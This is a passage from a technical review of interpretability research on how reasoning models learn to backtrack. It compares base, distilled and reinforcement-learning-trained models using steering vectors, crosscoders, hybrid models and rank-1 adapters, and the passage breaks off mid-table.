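Together, the confidence direction and the value axis support the view that backtracking after an answer depends partly on an internal estimate of confidence. The two teams built their directions from different material, and both directions change the model's statements about its answer as well as whether it reconsiders. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found a similar link outside reasoning traces. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, they gave Gemma 3 27B, an ordinary chat model, factual questions with the option of not answering. Steering it from low to high confidence lowered the share of questions it declined from 66.5% to 7.0%. Their vectors were at most 6% as long as the typical activation, so the result is less likely to come from strong steering forcing the model into unnatural states. But they built the vector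 partly from the model's preference for answering over declining, which would help it change that choice.

None of this shows how much the estimate matters when nobody is steering the model. The Maryland team found only a weak correlation between a model's stated confidence at a proposal and whether it stopped there, 0.15 over all proposals and 0.22 within single traces. Because stopping is a yes-or-no outcome and most proposals are not final, the correlation over all proposals could reach only about 0.59 even if confidence ranked them perfectly. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, the correlation over all proposals was 0.01.

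The activations track stopping better than the ratings do. On the 500 test proposals, the activation's position along the confidence direction correlated with stopping at 0.49 in OLMo-3 and 0.64 in Qwen3, where the highest possible value was 0.87. In the distilled model, the correlation was zero, although the same measure did predict the chance of a backtracking word. Only the distilled model had no reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning may be what connects confidence to stopping. Three models from different families can't establish that, and the researchers propose following the direction through successive stages of training.

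Models can also stop for reasons other than confidence. Some unsteered traces ended with a phrase like "Given how much time I have spent, I think I will go with", followed by an answer that the model had expressed little confidence in.

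## A backtracking direction that already exists in the base model

The steering vectors for backtracking and confidence described so far come from models that had already learned to reason, so they can't show whether that training created the signals. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues compare the base model Llama-3.1-8B with the distilled Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made from it by training it only to imitate R1's outputs. They find a direction in the base model's activations that can be used for steering. Steering with it makes the distilled model backtrack but doesn't have this effect on the base model.

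### Two models reading the same traces

A base model seldom backtracks, so the text it writes contains few examples to average over. The team therefore had the distilled model write reasoning traces for 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences that backtrack. They then ran both models on the same traces and computed a difference of means from each model's activations.

Ward's team also took the activations from a different part of the text. The original steering vectors were averaged mostly over the backtracking sentence, including its "Wait". Ward's team tried windows at various distances and got the strongest effect from tokens 8 to 13 places before the backtrack, usually near the start of the previous sentence. In the invented trace about multiples of 7, where sentence 5 is the backtrack, the window would cover roughly the words "21, and that is" in sentence 4, where the model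 finds a solution it had missed in its earlier count. Because the window ends before the "Wait", the vector can't simply contain the model's reaction to that word. The team takes the timing as a sign that the direction helps cause the backtrack, but something that comes earlier isn't necessarily a cause.

The most effective vectors for both models came from around layer 10 of 32. The base model's direction made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" about as often as the distilled model's own direction did. The two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, while two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. Some similarity is expected, because fine-tuning changes most activations only a little and both models process the same text. The effect of the base model's direction on the distilled model is therefore stronger evidence that the base model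 already has a backtracking direction.

Neither direction made the base model backtrack, possibly because its later layers use the same signal differently. Suppose the state at layer 10 consists of two numbers, and in both models the first rises from 1 to 2 when a step looks doubtful. The difference of means is then (1, 0) in both. In the distilled model, later layers make "wait" more likely as the first number grows. In the base model, they use that number for something else, such as predicting that the next sentence will hedge. Adding (1, 0) then causes backtracking only in the distilled model. If the real models work this way, fine-tuning only had to attach a new behavior to an existing signal.

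### Could the base model backtrack in the right setting?

The base model may have failed to backtrack partly because it doesn't normally write long, exploratory traces, so it had little to reconsider when pushed to do so. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, gave the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B reasoning that the distilled version had written, cut off just before a "wait". The pretrained model then wrote "wait", "recheck", "reconsider" or a similar word in 18.6% of cases, compared with 0.6% when it worked alone. The distilled model did so almost every time.

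Zhu and colleagues also steered pretrained models, but by amplifying what was already there:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}\,\langle\mathbf{h},\mathbf{v}\rangle$$

Here **h** is the activation, **v** is a difference-of-means vector for reflection, α sets the strength, and the angle brackets give the amount of **v** in the activation. With **v** = (1, 0) and α = 0.5, the state (2, 1) becomes (3, 1), while (0, 1) stays the same. Applying this change to the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B raised its MATH-500 score from 44.8% to 56.8% and doubled the length of its responses. The experiment measured accuracy and length, so it doesn't show whether the model reflected more often.

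Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, got a result closer to Ward's with Qwen models distilled from R1. Switching off features active on words such as "Wait" made those words less likely in the distilled models but changed almost nothing in the base models. Manipulating the features also did not make a base model correct itself more. So the evidence from Qwen is mixed. A fairer test of Llama's base model would be to steer it while it continues a trace that the distilled model began.

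### Controls and the word count

To check that the effect was specific to the backtracking direction, the team steered the distilled model in five other ways: adding the mean activation, adding random noise, scaling up each activation, and adding the vectors for deduction and for initializing. The backtracking direction had a much larger effect on "wait" than any of these.

Random noise did make "wait" somewhat more common, though. The researchers noticed that the steered text stayed coherent and seemed to backtrack more, but left the reason for later work. Models may sometimes react to the disturbance itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that the Llama-3.3-70B chat model, when steered off topic, occasionally wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, while Llama-3.1-8B almost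 never did. Part of any steering vector's effect on backtracking may therefore come from disturbance alone, and only the increase beyond what noise produces can be attributed to the direction.

Counting words is also an imperfect way to measure backtracking. GPT-4o classified 63% of sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the highest steering strength in the comparison. This drop doesn't undermine the main result. If steering made sentences containing "wait" five times as common, those GPT-4o classified as backtracking would still become almost four times as common. When the researchers judged the sentences themselves, they accepted about 83% as backtracking, and they found that GPT-4o sometimes labeled real backtracking as uncertainty.

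### What the direction does not do

A direction could make a model write "wait" more often by directly raising that word's probability at the output. The researchers tested this with the logit lens, averaging the direction's effect on every token that contains "wait" or "but". The base model's direction at layer 10 did not noticeably favor these tokens. Directions from later layers did, but they worked less well for steering. The test rules out a direct effect on the word's probability, but the 22 layers after layer 10 could still use the direction to make "wait" more likely, and in the distilled model they evidently do something similar.

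This may also explain an apparent conflict with Galichin and colleagues, who found none of their 46 reasoning features in the base model on ordinary text. They chose layer-19 features that are active around words like "wait". An early signal could exist in both models, while the later features that use it to produce "wait" appear only after fine-tuning.

The team also measured how strong the direction is in ordinary traces, without steering. It was present throughout much of the text, including many passages with no backtracking, and some backtracks occurred without it. The team had expected it to stand out before a backtrack. Steering with the direction also worked only at moderate strengths, not at small ones.

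The researchers suggest that the distilled model combines several signals. Suppose it writes "wait" when three signals add up to more than 3, and each is usually about 0.5. Steering only one of them would produce "wait" only if it raised that signal above 2, far beyond its usual level. The direction alone would then predict backtracking poorly, even though steering strongly along it causes backtracking. If they are right, the study found one of the signals, and the others are still unknown.

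### Crosscoders

Ward's team decided in advance to look for backtracking. A crosscoder instead learns features from two models at once, without labels, and indicates which features the models share. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic as a variant of the sparse autoencoder. For each token it reads the activations of both models, computes a single list of feature activations f, and uses that list to rebuild both models' activations. Each feature k has two output vectors, one for each model. Training minimizes

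$$\sum_{m}\lVert \mathbf{a}_m-\mathbf{a}'_m\rVert^2+\sum_k f_k\big(\lVert\mathbf{d}_{k,\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_{k,\text{tuned}}\rVert\big)$$

where **a** is model m's real activation, **a**′ is the rebuilt one, and **d** is an output vector. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second charges for every active feature in proportion to the combined length of its two vectors. If a feature helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model, a long base vector costs something and gains nothing, so training shrinks it toward zero. Comparing the two lengths therefore sorts the features. If the fine-tuned vector makes up half of the combined length, the feature is shared. If it makes up nearly all of it, the feature belongs to the fine-tuned model, and if almost none, to the base model.

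Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Only four to five thousand features were specific to each model. For a few thousand of the shared features, the two models' output vectors pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, and the researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways. Ward's result looks like an example of this, although his team used a different method.

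The sorting is not exact. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that features exclusive to one model tend to activate on a lot of text and mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret.

### Features that raise or lower the chance of "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on the same two Llama models, at layer 15. To find the features that matter for "wait", they cut 620 of the distilled model's traces just before the first "wait" and estimated how much the word's probability would change if a feature were off:

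$$m_j = M - M(f_j\leftarrow 0) \;\approx\; f_j\,\big(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{a}} M\big)$$

M is the total probability of all spellings of "wait", and the right-hand side uses a gradient approximation, as attribution patching does. If a feature's activation is 2 and each unit adds 0.05 to the probability of "wait", its score is +0.10. The team kept the 50 features with the highest scores, which promote "wait", and the 50 with the lowest, which suppress it.

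The base and distilled models share many of the features that promote "wait" and many of those that suppress it. None of the promoting features is found only in the base model, but a surprisingly large number of the suppressing features are found only in the distilled model. Fine-tuning seems to have added features that suppress reconsidering as well as features that promote it, which makes sense because the model must eventually stop. The promoting features were most active on "wait" and "But". The suppressing features were more varied, and some were active where a trace restarts or concludes.

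The team tested steering on one problem, finding three prime numbers that add up to 100. They began at the token before the model's first "wait" and generated up to 200 tokens at each of ten strengths. Steering with one feature made the model go back to its initial approach, and another made it drift into recalling unrelated news. Adding a third made it conclude, while subtracting it made it look for other possibilities. A fourth produced long strings of "I don't know". Three of these four features suppress "wait". Most of the features that promote "wait" only produced "WaitWait…" when steered strongly, and the team's best guess is that they affect little beyond the word itself.

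Troitskii and colleagues describe these effects as reasoning patterns. The restarts and conclusions fit that description, but a model that repeats "I don't know how many" has probably broken down rather than become uncertain. A test on 100 MATH-500 problems gives a better idea of how much steering degrades the output. The team steered only the first 100 tokens because steering throughout degraded the text. A small language model then rated, from 1 to 100, how well the result matched the intended behavior.

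| Feature | Effect on "wait" | Accuracy (81% unsteered) | Change in median length | Match to intended behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | suppresses | 84% | +28% | 83 |
| 744 | suppresses | 81% | +39% | 58 |
| 25929 | suppresses | 79% | +21% | 31 |
| 31748 | promotes | 61% | +45% | 36 |

The three suppressing features left accuracy roughly unchanged, given the small sample. The promoting feature lowered accuracy by 20 points and lengthened the traces most. All four made traces longer, so even a feature that lowers the chance of "wait" at one point can lead to more text overall. After reading the outputs, the team thinks the ratings are too low.

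These experiments steered only the distilled model, so they don't test whether the shared features would act differently in the base model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, another crosscoder analysis, does conclude that supervised fine-tuning repurposes shared features and suppresses some features of the base model.

### Doubt, difficulty or something else

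Nobody knows what Ward's direction represents. Ward and colleagues tested whether it represents something abstract, such as uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive. A general signal of doubt or difficulty would fit most of the findings. Pretraining could plausibly produce one, since it would help the model predict whether a writer will hedge or correct a claim. Such a signal would be present in much text without backtracking, and it wouldn't directly make "wait" more likely. The confidence direction in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* also controls backtracking, but in the distilled Qwen-32B it worked best about 70% of the way through the network, while Ward's worked best about a third of the way through. The two directions could be stages of one computation or separate signals.

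The direction could also represent a statement of a result rather than doubt. Models often reconsider just after stating a result, so the text before a backtrack may differ from average text for that reason alone. Comparing result sentences that led to a backtrack with those that didn't would separate these possibilities. If the direction represents doubt, adding it should also lower the model's stated confidence, and the direction should be stronger after a wrong step than after a right one in the same wording.

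Even if the direction represents ordinary doubt, the main result would stand, because the base model would represent doubt without backtracking in response. But the claim would be narrower. Fine-tuning would have trained the model to respond to doubt by backtracking, and the base model would not have contained anything specific to backtracking.

The study also covers only one pair of models, and its reasoning model was trained by distillation. The post describes backtracking as an emergent behavior of models trained with reinforcement learning, but the experiments don't include one. Models trained that way might reuse more of what the base model already has, since Venhoff and colleagues (2026) found that steering base models recovered a much larger share of the gain from reinforcement learning than of the gain from distillation.

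In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors while leaving all of a model's weights unchanged. A single vector at one layer recovered much of the accuracy gain from full training. But the last-layer vector mainly made the model open its answer with "To" (in Qwen2.5-Math-7B) or "Step" (in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), and adding "To" to the prompt gave Qwen about three-quarters of that vector's gain. The last-layer vector therefore reuses something the model could already do, but not a backtracking signal. Repeating Ward's experiment on an Open-Reasoner-Zero model and its Qwen2.5 base would show whether reinforcement learning uses the same kind of direction.

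## Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

Llama's base model and its distilled version share a backtracking direction, but this is only one signal in one pair of models. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues try to account for the whole difference between a base model and a reasoning model. They leave the base model's weights unchanged, steer it with a few vectors while it writes, and measure how close it comes to the reasoning model's accuracy. They argue that if the steered base model does nearly as well, training mostly taught the model when to use abilities it already had.

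The experiment covers nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models are Open-Reasoner-Zero models trained by zero-RL, four are R1 distilled models trained by imitation, and the last is QwQ-32B, trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning.

### Sorting sentences into kinds of reasoning step

The team had the reasoning models answer 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro and split the traces into 430,122 sentences. They averaged the activations within each sentence and trained sparse autoencoders on the averages. These autoencoders have only 5 to 50 features, compared with 65,536 in the one Galichin's team trained, and at most three features are active on any sentence. With so few features, each has to cover a broad kind of sentence, so the autoencoder sorts sentences into groups.

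The team tried six layers and ten sizes for each model and settled on 5 to 15 groups. OpenAI's o4-mini named each group from 200 example sentences. The groups for the 1.5-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model include "Step-by-Step Planning", "Substitution and Computation" and "Answer Declaration". The groups for the distilled Llama-8B include "Restating the Question", "Self-Checking" and "Expressing Uncertainty".

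Small autoencoders are also more stable than large ones. When the team retrained one five times with different random seeds, 93% of the features matched between runs, compared with the 30% they cite for a large autoencoder. A person also named 15 groups without seeing o4-mini's names. Eight of that person's names were equivalent to o4-mini's, and six partly matched.

### One vector for each kind of step

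The next stage finds a vector in the base model for each group. The reasoning model wrote solutions to 9,794 questions, about half of them from the MATH dataset, and the base model then processed the same text. At each position, the team compared the base model's most likely next token with the one the reasoning model had written. Where the two differed, the autoencoder used the reasoning model's activations to assign the position to a group.

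The team then trained the vectors on these positions, along with a small network that sets the steering strength:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha(\mathbf{h},c)\,\mathbf{v}_c$$

Here **h** is the base model's residual stream about 37% of the way through the network, c is the group, **v** is that group's vector, and α is the strength. Training adjusts the vectors and the strength network to make the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token.

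Unlike a difference of means, this procedure looks for any direction that makes the model produce the desired words. The base model's later layers still do the rest of the computation with their original weights, so the team treats success as evidence that the base model already had the ability.

### The hybrid model

To solve a new problem, the hybrid runs both models on the same text. When both predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. When their predictions differ, the autoencoder identifies the group that is most active in the reasoning model at that moment, the hybrid inserts the corresponding vector into the base model, and the base model generates the token.

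Suppose the base model is about to answer a word problem with a bare number, while the reasoning model would start with "To". The autoencoder might assign this position to "Step-by-Step Planning". With the planning vector added, the base model might write "To" or "First", or it might still write the number. The hybrid copies the reasoning model's token only where the base model would have written it anyway.

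The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

On MATH-500, the base model of the distilled Qwen-32B scored 61.0%, the hybrid 66.4% and the distilled model 97.5%. The hybrid recovered 5.4 of the 36.5 points between the base and distilled models, or 14.8%. The table gives this percentage for all nine pairs on GSM8K, MATH-500 and 1,000 other problems from the MATH dataset.

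| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | zero-RL | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% | 5–7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | zero-RL | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 5–9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | zero-RL | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 6–7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | zero-RL | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 12% |
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | imitation | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% | 12–16% |
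| Distilled Llama-8B | imitation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% | 13–18% |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | imitation | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 13–15% |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | imitation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 23–24% |
| QwQ-32B | imitation, then RL | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 22–29% |

A negative figure means that steering made the base model worse, and a figure above 100% means that the hybrid beat the reasoning model. In their abstract, Venhoff's team reports average recoveries of 76% for the zero-RL models and 11% for the distilled ones. The 76% matches the table, but the four distilled models average 8.5%. That average rises to 11% if QwQ-32B is counted as distilled.

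The three 32-billion-parameter models make the best comparison because they all started from Qwen2.5-32B and score between 95% and 99% on MATH-500. On that benchmark, the hybrid gained 20.7 points with the zero-RL model and 5.4 with each of the other two. The comparison is much less even at 1.5 billion parameters because the base models differ. The distilled model started from a version of Qwen specialized for mathematics and went from 66.5% to 93.4%, while the zero-RL model started from the general version and went from 39.1% to 58.6%. The zero-RL hybrid therefore had a smaller gap to recover, 19.5 points compared with 26.9.

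### Removing one part at a time

The team tested the hybrid by degrading one component at a time in the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter zero-RL pairs. In both pairs, the complete hybrid recovers about 77% of the gap between the base and reasoning models, averaged over GSM8K and MATH-500.

| Change to the hybrid | Recovery in the two pairs |
|---|---|
| A randomly chosen group's vector instead of the right one | 20% to 28% |
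| Random directions of the same length, with the right group and strength | −28% and −13% |
| Random directions and random groups, keeping only the trained strength network | −8% and −1% |
| Steering at random positions instead of where the models disagree | −8% (1.5B) and 28% (32B) |

Each ingredient therefore matters. The first row also shows that a trained vector helps somewhat even when it's for the wrong kind of step, perhaps because all the vectors push the base model toward working through a problem at length. This baseline recovery of 20% to 28% is about as high as the average for the larger distilled models and QwQ-32B. Their vectors might give only this general push, but the team didn't repeat the tests on those pairs.

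### Does reinforcement learning only teach when?

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out. However, the reasoning model runs alongside the base model throughout and determines where to steer and which vector to use. The researchers regard this guidance as the knowledge of "when" that they wanted to isolate, but it may include more than timing.

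Contrary to the paper's argument, a few vectors applied now and then can contain enough information to specify a correct answer. In a 500-token solution with 12% of the tokens steered, the reasoning model makes about 60 choices among 15 groups, which is up to 234 bits of information. A three-digit answer needs about 10. It's unlikely that the base model could decode an answer from such a signal, but a simpler leak is possible. Suppose the base model is about to write that 3 + 4 is 6 and the reasoning model would write 7. The disagreement triggers steering at that digit, and any push there may be enough to make the base model switch to its second choice. The hybrid would then get help with arithmetic as well as with timing. Choosing the positions and groups from the base model's own activations would remove this help.

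Another line of work avoids the problem by not using a reasoning model. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning, without changing any of the model's weights, match fully trained models on standard mathematics benchmarks. Such a vector is the same at every token, so it can't specify when to plan, calculate or conclude. If it is enough, the base model must work out much of the timing itself once it is pushed into the right mode. This supports the claim that the base model already knows how to reason, but it also suggests that saying reinforcement learning teaches the model when to use its reasoning skills overstates the role of that training.

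Part of the recovered accuracy may also come from a change in how the answer starts. Sinii and colleagues trained a last-layer vector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B that mainly made the model open with "To", and it closed over half of the gap to full training. Venhoff's team gave the base model and the hybrid a bare question-and-answer prompt so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. But a better prompt might produce some of the same gains, so it would be useful to also test the base model with the step-by-step instruction.

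The risk that a high recovery has a mundane cause is clearer in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which studied a short reinforcement learning run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. The study followed the same autoencoder features through training and found that training mainly strengthened features for arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting. Adding those features to the starting model recovered about 80% of the gain, but mostly by getting the model to put its answer inside the required tags. This steering raised the share of tagged answers from 9% to 60%, and it raised accuracy from 5% to 19% when the grader required the tags. When the grader ignored the tags, accuracy barely changed. Venhoff's team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers and checked its grades against a person's, so missing tags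 are unlikely to explain their result.

Du's team also found some real improvement, with accuracy regardless of tags rising from 30% to 41% after 2,000 more training steps. To test whether reinforcement learning had made new problems solvable, they took 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right after it. The untrained model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts, although a single attempt succeeded only 23.5% of the time. On these problems, training made successful attempts more likely but did not make any problem newly solvable.

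Other researchers disagree about how far this extends. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), one analysis found that reinforcement learning materially changes fewer than 3% of token positions, and that the token it promotes was always among the base model's top five. That fits well with the 5% to 12% of tokens steered in the zero-RL pairs. But *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) cites one study that found reinforcement learning does extend a base model's ability when the grading covers intermediate steps as well as the final answer, and another that found prolonged training uncovers strategies the base model can't reach.

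Venhoff's results are compatible with such an extension. The two larger zero-RL models recovered 88% and 94% of the gap on GSM8K, but only about 50% to 60% on the harder MATH problems. The vectors can't supply the remaining 40% to 50%, which could come from a new ability, better arithmetic over long solutions, or behavior too varied for 15 vectors at one layer to capture. The smaller models don't show this drop, but their reasoning versions solved under 64% of the MATH problems, so the hybrids had less to match.

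All three benchmarks are mathematical, and none is as hard as the AIME. Every model had to finish within 2,048 tokens, a small fraction of a long trace. The groups lean toward mathematics, as the researchers acknowledge, which makes the method harder to test on other subjects.

### Does imitation teach how?

In their paper's plain-language summary, Venhoff and colleagues infer from the low recovery that imitation taught the distilled models "genuinely new skills". They are more careful in the limitations section, where they say the method may instead have found poor vectors for these models.

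The vectors for zero-RL models fit their training data much better, and the hybrids that use those vectors recover more. The abstract describes these as two independent findings that agree, but they are closely linked, because vectors that fit badly for any reason also lead to low recovery.

One reason could be style. A distilled model writes "Okay, so I need to figure out" where a base model would start calculating, so the two disagree more often and over more superficial differences. In the distilled Qwen-14B, 65% of the steering on GSM8K and 82% on MATH-500 went to the group for restating the problem. Nearly all of the rest went to remarks such as "Let me think", and less than 1% went to calculation. The hybrid still gained 4 to 6 points. The problem seems to be that nearly all of the steering went to the model's manner of speaking, more than that the method failed to reproduce new skills.

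The researchers suggest that recovery is higher in larger distilled models because larger base models can already perform more of the steps R1 uses. Larger models may also respond better to steering. The large zero-RL model kept a 28% recovery with steering at random positions, while the small one's fell below zero.

A controlled experiment in *Select and Improve* (2026) gives better support for the idea that imitation supplies methods and reinforcement learning selects among them. Models first imitated solutions that used only forward reasoning, only backward reasoning or a mixture. The forward-only models then solved almost all of the short problems suited to their method and 60% to 65% of those suited to the other, and the backward-only models showed a similar pattern. Reinforcement learning extended each model's method to longer problems, but accuracy then leveled off at about 60% for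 the forward-only models and 50% for the backward-only ones. Models that had imitated both methods did better because reinforcement learning could select between them.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives evidence against the claim that imitation teaches new abilities. It cites several studies in which imitation mainly reshapes a model's behavior and creates little new ability. The shared direction in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* also suggests that a distilled model can learn to backtrack partly by using representations already in its base model. The hybrid could not reproduce what imitation taught, but that may or may not have been new.

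### Backtracking is missing from the zero-RL groups

Venhoff and colleagues give backtracking and verification as examples of the steps a reasoning model learns to deploy, but none of the groups they found in the zero-RL models corresponds to either. The closest is "Evaluating Options" in the 32-billion-parameter model, which covers sentences that weigh one candidate answer. By contrast, the distilled models have groups such as "Reevaluation Signals" and "Verifying Intermediate Results", and QwQ-32B has "Meta-Cognitive Check-ins". The high recovery for zero-RL models therefore concerns planning, calculating, recalling formulas and stating answers, and doesn't show that the base model could already backtrack.

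In the paper's example, the steered Qwen2.5-32B checked its answer without being steered toward checking. The problem asks for the largest possible |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The model wrote some code, reported a maximum of 1, and then wrote that this "seems to be an underestimation". It tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, found that these values meet the conditions it had set, and gave the correct answer, 17. The unsteered base model got the problem wrong. About 12% of the tokens were steered, toward six groups that include calculation and problem decomposition. We can't tell from one example whether the base model produced the doubt by itself once steering had kept it working, or whether a vector with another label prompted it.

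The survey of supervised fine-tuning also cites studies in which models trained to imitate only the shortest solutions did not learn backtracking, while models trained by reinforcement learning did. This suggests that rewards can bring out backtracking without demonstrations. It is weak evidence about imitation in general, because the shortest solutions contain no backtracking to imitate.

### Recovering the gain with a rank-1 adapter

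Another way to measure what training adds is to ask how small a change to the weights would produce the same gain. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by imitation on 1,000 of R1's traces. A full fine-tune can change every weight. A rank-1 adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two vectors to each weight matrix W:

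$$W'\mathbf{x} = W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}\,(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

If **a** is (1, 0), **b** is (0, 2) and the input **x** is (3, 1), the adapter adds (0, 6). Each piece acts like a steering vector **b** whose strength depends on the input at each token. The whole adapter has 448 such pieces and less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tune | Share of the gain |
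|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

On the AIME, the full fine-tune solved 11 more problems than the starting model, and the adapter solved 8 more. This seems to conflict with Venhoff's result, because the adapter, a tiny change, captured most of what the model learned by imitation.

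The two experiments started from different baselines, though. The adapter started from a chat model that already scored 83.4% on MATH-500, while Venhoff's hybrid started from the base version of the same model, which scored 61.0% with a bare prompt, so the hybrid had further to improve. The adapter also had less to learn. Ward and colleagues note that 1,000 traces probably don't teach everything that larger datasets do, and DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for its distilled models. The adapter also acts on all 64 layers, while each of Venhoff's vectors acts on one. The adapter result therefore weakens the claim that imitation must install new skills, since failure at one layer doesn't imply failure at all of them.

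One piece of the adapter responds consistently to "Wait", and an autoencoder trained on the adapter's activations found a feature for "Hmm" and similar hesitations. The researchers steered with pieces of the adapter to test whether they cause hesitation and revision, but the results were inconclusive. Steering had an effect only at strengths more than 50 times the normal activation, and the model then tended to write "Wait". This may be a reaction to the disturbance, since random noise also made "wait" somewhat more common in the distilled Llama-8B.

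### Newly active attention heads

*Thinking Sparks!* compares circuits before and after training. The researchers used a method related to attribution patching to estimate which connections matter for the opening of a solution, and kept the strongest as the circuit. Training does not add attention heads to a model, so a "new" head is an existing one that enters the circuit only after training.

For the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the circuit for AIME problems had 56 attention heads. The distilled R1 model of the same size had 32 new heads, and the starting model had 34 after it was trained to imitate reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning produced fewer, 19 with one mathematics dataset and 20 with GSM8K. About half of the new heads from imitation training appeared within 100 steps and most of them stayed, while during reinforcement learning heads entered and left the circuit as the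 reward rose and fell.

*Thinking Sparks!* concludes that reinforcement learning mostly makes better use of existing pathways, which agrees with Venhoff's main result that imitation changes the model's internal mechanisms more than reinforcement learning does. An exception was Llama-3.2-1B, in which reinforcement learning activated many more attention heads after step 500. The paper suggests that a weaker starting model needs broader changes. If so, Venhoff's conclusion would apply only to models that already have the necessary skills.

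The head counts may also partly reflect style. To find a trained model's circuit, the researchers contrasted openings like "Okay, so I have this problem" with openings like "To determine the molecular", and they reversed the contrast for the starting model. Imitation directly trains a model to write in the first style, so some of the extra heads may support that style rather than reasoning.

Disabling attention heads gave mixed results. In the distilled Qwen-1.5B, disabling 5 to 10 of the new heads lowered the 2025 AIME score from 26.6% to 16.6%, but on two other benchmarks it did less damage than disabling heads found only in the starting model's circuit. In the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, disabling the new heads raised the 2024 AIME score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Disabling about 10 heads that emerged in the team's own imitation run reduced every score to nearly zero. The model had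 therefore come to depend on those heads, but they may not do anything specific to reasoning, because disabling heads from a trivia circuit also reduced the distilled Qwen-1.5B's score to zero.

The three measures use different starting models, so their percentages and counts can't be compared directly. Qwen2.5-32B would allow a direct comparison because it has a zero-RL descendant, a distilled one and one trained by both methods. Researchers could train the same kind of rank-1 adapter on the base model with traces from each descendant, then compare the share of each descendant's gain that the adapter recovers. If distillation installs new skills that reinforcement learning doesn't, the adapter should recover most of the zero-RL model's gain but much less of the distilled model's.

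## Where the word "wait" comes from

When Venhoff's team sorted the sentences of zero-RL models by kind, no group corresponded to backtracking or checking. Those models also hardly ever write "wait". Kou and colleagues measured how often 120 models write the word, including base models, zero-RL models and models trained to imitate reasoning traces. They gave each model mathematics problems, mainly from MATH-500, counted every spelling of "wait" in the output, and divided by the number of tokens. Where developers had released intermediate checkpoints, the team counted there too, which shows when in training the word appeared. They treat the word as absent from a model that writes it less than once per 20,000 tokens.

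### Which kinds of training supply the word

Eighteen of the models were trained with zero-RL from nine Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral base models whose outputs lacked the word "wait". The training raised MATH-500 accuracy by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18 runs. After zero-RL, Mistral-Small-24B produced seven matches for the word in 1.5 million tokens, and the few genuine ones were all "But wait!" written after the final answer.

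Kou's team counted a released run only if they could reproduce at least half its published accuracy and fewer than 20% of its responses hit the length limit. They added this rule after some runs scored far below their published results, but the result changes little without it (22 of 23 runs instead of 17 of 18).

The cleanest comparison is among four models descended from Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and the model described in *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open reinforcement learning system, were trained with zero-RL. The other two learned from reasoning traces.

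| Model | Training after pretraining | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
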